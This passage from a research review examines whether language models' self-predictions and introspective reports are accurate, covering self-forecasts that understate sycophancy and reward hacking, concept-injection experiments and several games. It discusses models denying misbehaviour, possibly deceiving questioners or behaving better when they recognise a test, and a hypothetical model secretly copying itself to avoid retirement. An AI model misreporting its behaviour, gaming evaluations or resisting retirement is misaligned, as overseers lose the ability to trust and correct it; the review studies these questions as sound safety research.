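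Without any instructions about what to value, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5 in the questionnaire and close to zero in every game. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. Abels and colleagues then used the preferences fitted to the questionnaire to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead no longer matters. These predictions underestimated each model's own payoff in every game.

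The models looked more generous in the questionnaire than in the games, but they were making choices in both settings, not predictions. In the games, they were also told which fixed rule their partner would follow. A model could reasonably give less weight to the earnings of a scripted partner, so the difference may reflect the situation rather than a flattering answer. Still, anyone who used the questionnaire to forecast the models' behaviour in the games would have consistently overestimated their generosity.

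### From questionnaires to agents

The distance is greater for an agent, a model connected to tools and memory that works through many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that short questions about hypothetical situations are poor evidence of what an agent will do. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it would. An agent in that position would have to work out the news from an e-mail about a software update, amid chat messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would present copying itself as an option.

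The example shows two of the differences they describe, in what the model reads and what it can do. An agent also responds to the results of its earlier actions, and the surrounding software prompts it to plan and remember. Researchers who treat the questionnaire answer as a prediction must also assume that the model knows how it would act under these conditions and reports what it knows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt both assumptions. A model's original training text contains no record of its own behaviour, and later training rarely rewards self-prediction. Even if the model knew how it would act, it might deceive the questioner or give the answer the questioner seems to want.

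They also cite research on people. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people's answers to a hypothetical moral problem differed more from their real behaviour when they were given less context. Bostyn and colleagues found that answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem did not predict decisions in a real-life version. People also tend to misreport sensitive behaviour in their own favour, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. These findings are a reason to check the assumption in language models, but they can't establish that models share the bias, because models' answers and behaviour come from a different kind of training.

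The argument explains why questionnaire answers might be wrong, but most of the differences between a question and an agent's situation do not imply that the answers will be too favourable. The lean also does not depend on those differences. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy and reward hacking tests, the model answered ordinary exam questions without tools and had seen the exact questions before making its forecast, yet it underestimated its misbehaviour by 0.09 and 0.21 respectively. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite more direct evidence of a lean for agents: models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when they run as agents. They regard this evidence as preliminary and accept that the question is open.

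A flattering bias remains possible even where stated preferences predict behaviour, as some studies have found they do in some settings. Blandfort and Pawar cite several of these studies, including *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) by Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. But they point out that such studies don't compare the results with forecasts made without consulting the model, so a match could come from traits that AI assistants share. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), whose subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", reaches a less favourable conclusion about whether preferences predict behaviour, though it allows that models might act on their preferences in environments it did not test.

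### Why would forecasts be too favourable?

Lack of knowledge can explain why forecasts are inaccurate, but not why they shift in a particular direction when the prompt names the model. A model with no special knowledge of itself could give the same forecast for itself as for agents in general, and Blandfort and Pawar found that this would have been more accurate on average. Ignorance might still contribute if it leads the model to rely on an idealised picture of itself.

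That picture could come from how models are trained to describe themselves. A trained habit of presenting the assistant as harmless fits the errors better than ordinary modesty does. It would explain why the denials became stronger when a prompt made the misbehaviour explicit, and why different models' forecasts are biased by such similar amounts. On sycophancy, for example, a model's forecasts about itself had a bias of −0.09, and other models' forecasts about themselves had a bias of −0.08 when scored against that same model's behaviour. Modesty fits poorly because naming the model raised its forecasts of exam accuracy. Models did underestimate their own accuracy by 0.08 when they saw only a description, but they underestimated that of agents in general by 0.15.

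The bias can also take forms besides denial. When asked whether they would change their answer, a less accusatory way to pose the sycophancy question, some models gave varied forecasts but rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave way most.

Strategic misreporting would mean that a model knows how it would behave and hides it. On PropensityBench, direct questions about the model produced constant denials, but when Blandfort and Pawar asked in which of two situations it was more likely to use the forbidden tool, its answers correlated with its behaviour at 0.21. This seems to support strategic misreporting, since the comparisons drew out useful information that the direct answers lacked. However, that information need not have been about the model itself, because asking about agents in general gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.26.

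Other attempts to draw out hidden knowledge mostly failed. Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive topics, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of how common it is without anyone having to admit to it. Across four tests, the resulting forecasts had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. A prompt that used slang and the reassurance that "models do this all the time" stopped Llama 4 Maverick's denials on PropensityBench and produced a correlation of about 0.47, but it did not help with the other models.

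The denials also covered other companies' products. When six models answered the PropensityBench questions about each other by name, they all gave the same denial for every model. Self-protection would not obviously explain denials about a competitor, so a general tendency to deny wrongdoing by any named model seems more likely. This does not rule out strategic denial, and Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments cannot fully separate it from ignorance.

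Test recognition could affect either the prediction or the measured behaviour. If a model recognises the prediction prompt as a safety test, it may give the answer that the test seems to reward, which would produce the observed lean towards flattering answers. If it recognises the behavioural test and behaves better than usual, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low, and the real understatement will be larger than the measured one. Blandfort and Pawar did not control for this, so they cannot tell whether the frontier models that never misbehaved in some tests were well behaved or had recognised the test.

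Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking safety assessments on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way, and the same method could help here. Such a model might deny the behaviour when asked about itself. If it could still predict which situations were most likely to produce the behaviour, and did so better than an outsider with the same information, then it would be concealing something it knew. If it predicted no better than the outsider, the denial would be weak evidence of concealment, because the model might know nothing about the behaviour that the outsider couldn't infer.

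## Do introspection tests without a prediction prompt escape the problem?

Some researchers give models tasks that require them to use self-knowledge rather than describe themselves, which leaves less room for flattering answers or misread hypothetical questions. Others alter a model's activations and check whether its report changes. These tests avoid some effects of the prediction prompt but introduce effects of their own.

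### Acting on self-knowledge

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed an idea from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a test they expect to fail. In the Delegate Game, a model first answers several hundred hard questions, which gives a record of what it knows. It then sees the same questions in a new prompt, which gives it a fictional teammate and lists the teammate's results on other questions to show how often the teammate is right. The model either answers each question or hands it over, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should hand over the questions it got wrong before.

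A model could also hand over whatever looks hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore measured how strongly the model's decisions correlated with its earlier results after accounting for topic, question length and similar cues. Where possible, these included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models from 2024 and 2025, the highest correlation was 0.3. The highest was nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the model's earlier uncertainty instead of whether its answer had been right. The visible cues often predicted the decisions at least as well, even when they were misleading. For example, several models tended to hand over factual questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those.

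The game avoids hypothetical wording and doesn't invite the model to talk about itself, but it still compares behaviour in two different prompts. When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones, so the confidence they acted on may also have changed. Their decisions also depend on how willing they are to hand over questions in general, and OpenAI's models leaned strongly towards answering. Controlling for cues is also a weaker test than comparing the model with an outsider. The results of *Generalized Correctness Models* suggest that another model's decisions might fit the record about as well.

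Ackerman's Second Chance Game comes closer to self-prediction. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, presents the game as an alternative to asking a model how it would answer a question. The model sees a question it has answered before, with its answer hidden. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. A model that knows what it would have said can avoid choosing that answer again.

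Because any new prompt changes some answers, Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which says that the response "was lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. If n is the share of answers that change in the neutral version and g the share that change in the game, the score is

(g − n) / (1 − n)

If 20% of answers change in the neutral version and 60% in the game, the score is 0.5. The two prompts differ by only a few words, so the neutral version is a good measure of how much the surrounding text alone changes the answers. Most self-prediction studies don't include a comparable neutral prompt.

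Newer models generally scored higher, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman checked whether simpler strategies could explain the scores. A model choosing at random would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong, and a model choosing implausible options would not tend to pick its original second choice. In the interim report, four models picked their second choice in 44% to 73% of changed answers, compared with about a third by chance. In the later paper, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

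However, a model could succeed without thinking about its own earlier behaviour. It could treat the message as a clue about the question, infer that the best-looking option is wrong, and choose the next best. This is much like answering the quoted question in a prediction prompt. A model could also know what it said but fail because it doesn't believe the message, which would fit Ackerman's finding that models changed their answers less often when they had been more certain. One control would be to say that another, named model gave the wrong answer. If the tested model still avoided its own top choice just as often, the game would not be measuring anything specific to its own answers.

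### Other minds and one's own

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a later game to test whether models notice their own ignorance. The model plays a character in a room where people move objects between containers, leave and return. At the end, it learns who must name the contents of one container to win a point. It can ask someone for information or tell someone something, losing half a point either way, or it can pass. If its teammate must answer and missed a swap, the model should tell the teammate. If the model's own character must answer but left while others stayed in the room, the contents may have changed, so it should ask.

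Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models did as well as people when judging what other characters knew, but no model did notably better than chance when judging its own knowledge. With written reasoning, several models did as well as people on that task too.

The "self" in this game is a character in a story, and any careful reader could find the right move from the text. The task therefore doesn't require privileged access, although the result looks like a specific weakness in self-knowledge. The tasks also differ because the story describes the swap that the teammate missed, but when the model's own character has left, the model has to allow for a change that the story never mentions. This may explain part of the gap, although people did about equally well on both tasks. The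 effect of written reasoning is more relevant to self-prediction. Many studies forbid reasoning in the prediction prompt, and in this game such a ban can make a capable model fail even though nobody asks it for a prediction.

### Changing the network but not the prompt

Lindsey's concept injection keeps the prompt the same and changes the model's internal state. He obtained the activation pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activations after "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the pattern to the model's activations on some trials but not others. A trial was a success if the model coherently reported an injection and then named the concept. The report had to come before any mention of the word, so that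 the model could not have noticed the concept by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 control trials with no injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions more often.

The prompt's wording cannot explain the difference between trials with and without an injection, because it is the same in both. It can still affect how often a model reports an injection. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that Opus 4.1 had noticed the concept. The 20% figure therefore applies to one prompt, and a low rate under another would be weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Rubin and colleagues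 asked a model which sentence they had altered and found that the choice of layer matters too.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and then asked in the same conversation whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended. Adding it after the answer had no such effect. The model thus seems to compare the word with what it was about to say, using activations that remain available during a conversation. A model given a prediction prompt in a separate conversation doesn't have those activations, so a poor self-prediction score is weak evidence about this ability.

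Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama had 50. These rates count detection alone, so they are not comparable with Lindsey's 20%. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

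Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Many of its correct answers therefore probably came from the injection making it more likely to say the word.

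They also asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into another model, which is similar to the generic-subject control. At many layers, an injection into Qwen made it say yes to this question as often as to the question about itself. Even at a setting where the two rates differed, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than either of these, so a bias toward saying yes does not explain all of its detections at that setting. This bias cannot show up in trials without an injection, because the injection causes it.

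### Does noticing an anomaly count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. By this they mean that the report must come from a representation about the model's own state, such as "my normal processing was altered". In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect injections reliably without using such a representation.

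Singh and colleagues first examined tests in which a model learns to report on its own activations. In one, researchers used the model's activations to sort sentences into two groups, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. A trained self-description should matter little here, because the model doesn't have to describe itself in words. But the sentences contain clues to the labels. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the representations of the words as they enter the network, before the model has processed them in context. These classifiers matched or beat the model's own answers, so success on this test doesn't require privileged access. When the researchers constructed labels that did not follow the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

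*In-Context Neurofeedback* removed such clues. Four open models had to repeat the same sentence every turn while trying to raise an unexplained score, which the researchers computed from the model's activations. The effects were small and inconsistent. The experiment tested whether models could control their activations rather than report on them. The models also had to discover what raised the score by trial and error, so the weak results may partly reflect a difficult task.

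Concept injection requires privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals which trials contain an injection. Singh and colleagues doubt that it shows second-order computation. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but filled the prompt with lines saying that the model was obsessed with some concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection. The model could choose only between an injection and no injection, so "injection" may have been the closest answer available.

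The researchers then added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 40.2% of real injections correctly and 37.6% as prompt manipulations. It labeled 17.3% of manipulated prompts as injections. It could therefore distinguish the two somewhat but not reliably, as one would expect if it mostly detects that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not establish second-order computation, and they offer no direct test for it.

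One reply is to define introspection by its function. On this definition, a model that reports something unusual because its processing is unusual has reported a fact about itself, even if a simple anomaly detector produced the report. Comşa and Shanahan (*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, 2025) defend a "lightweight" definition of this kind, which requires only that the report be accurate and that the internal state help cause it. Lindsey also requires, among other things, that the model represent the state internally, but he concedes that he has not shown this directly and suggests an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise use functional definitions, but they think a term like "introspective awareness" encourages readers to assume the stronger sense.

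The anomaly detector may also be less trivial than it sounds. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that detecting an injection is the best existing test for ruling out reports that bypass the state they describe. The pattern for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection, so injecting it should not directly push the model to say that it has received one. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found moderate overlap between the components that report artificial changes and those that report naturally arising signals. That study leaves open whether models have privileged access without interventional training.

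### Beating an equally cheap method

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* proposes a stricter standard than the functional reading. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Similarly, in the paper's test of sampling temperature, models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Any reader of the prompt might have done the same.

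This standard is hard to meet for self-prediction on short tasks. Singh and colleagues read it as allowing the third party to sample the model's choices. Someone could therefore rerun the original task prompt, which takes about as much compute as a prediction prompt when the answer is one word, and reach the test-retest ceiling R. A model with any positive frame cost therefore fails the standard on such tasks, however far it is ahead of other models. On long agent tasks, where a rerun takes a lot of compute, it could meet the standard despite a large frame cost, provided that no outside forecast using equally little compute did better.

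Concept injection may also fail the standard if the third party can read activations. Rubin and colleagues' probe found the altered sentence more often than the model did, and running a trained probe takes very little computation. But the probe had to be trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model answered without any examples. The standard does not specify whether that training should count as part of the computation or as special knowledge.

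### Which findings depend on the frame cost?

If framing a question as self-prediction turned out to lower scores substantially, the findings most at risk would be negative results obtained with prediction prompts, such as the low scores of untrained models. Rankings of models by self-prediction score would also be doubtful. The improvement that Binder and colleagues obtained through training might largely reflect a reduction in this framing effect. The null result on grammar from Song, Mahowald and Hu would also be weaker if asking questions about sentences lowered scores in a similar way.

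Evidence that models detect injections would be unaffected, because it comes from comparing trials with the same prompt. The finding that classifiers can match models' reports using the input alone would also be unaffected. The score in the Second Chance Game already accounts for the effect of a new prompt, though not for a model's refusal to believe the message. The Delegate Game would be affected only if the loss caused by the prediction prompt came from a general sensitivity to wording, rather than from being asked for a prediction, because that sensitivity could also change the model's confidence between the game's two prompts.

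Lindsey prefers to call the prediction of one's own behaviour "self-modeling" and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. Under these definitions, a large frame cost would not count against introspection, and detecting an injection would not be evidence that a model can predict its own behaviour. Qwen could detect injections in half of all trials and still be unable to predict how often it would back down when a user objects.
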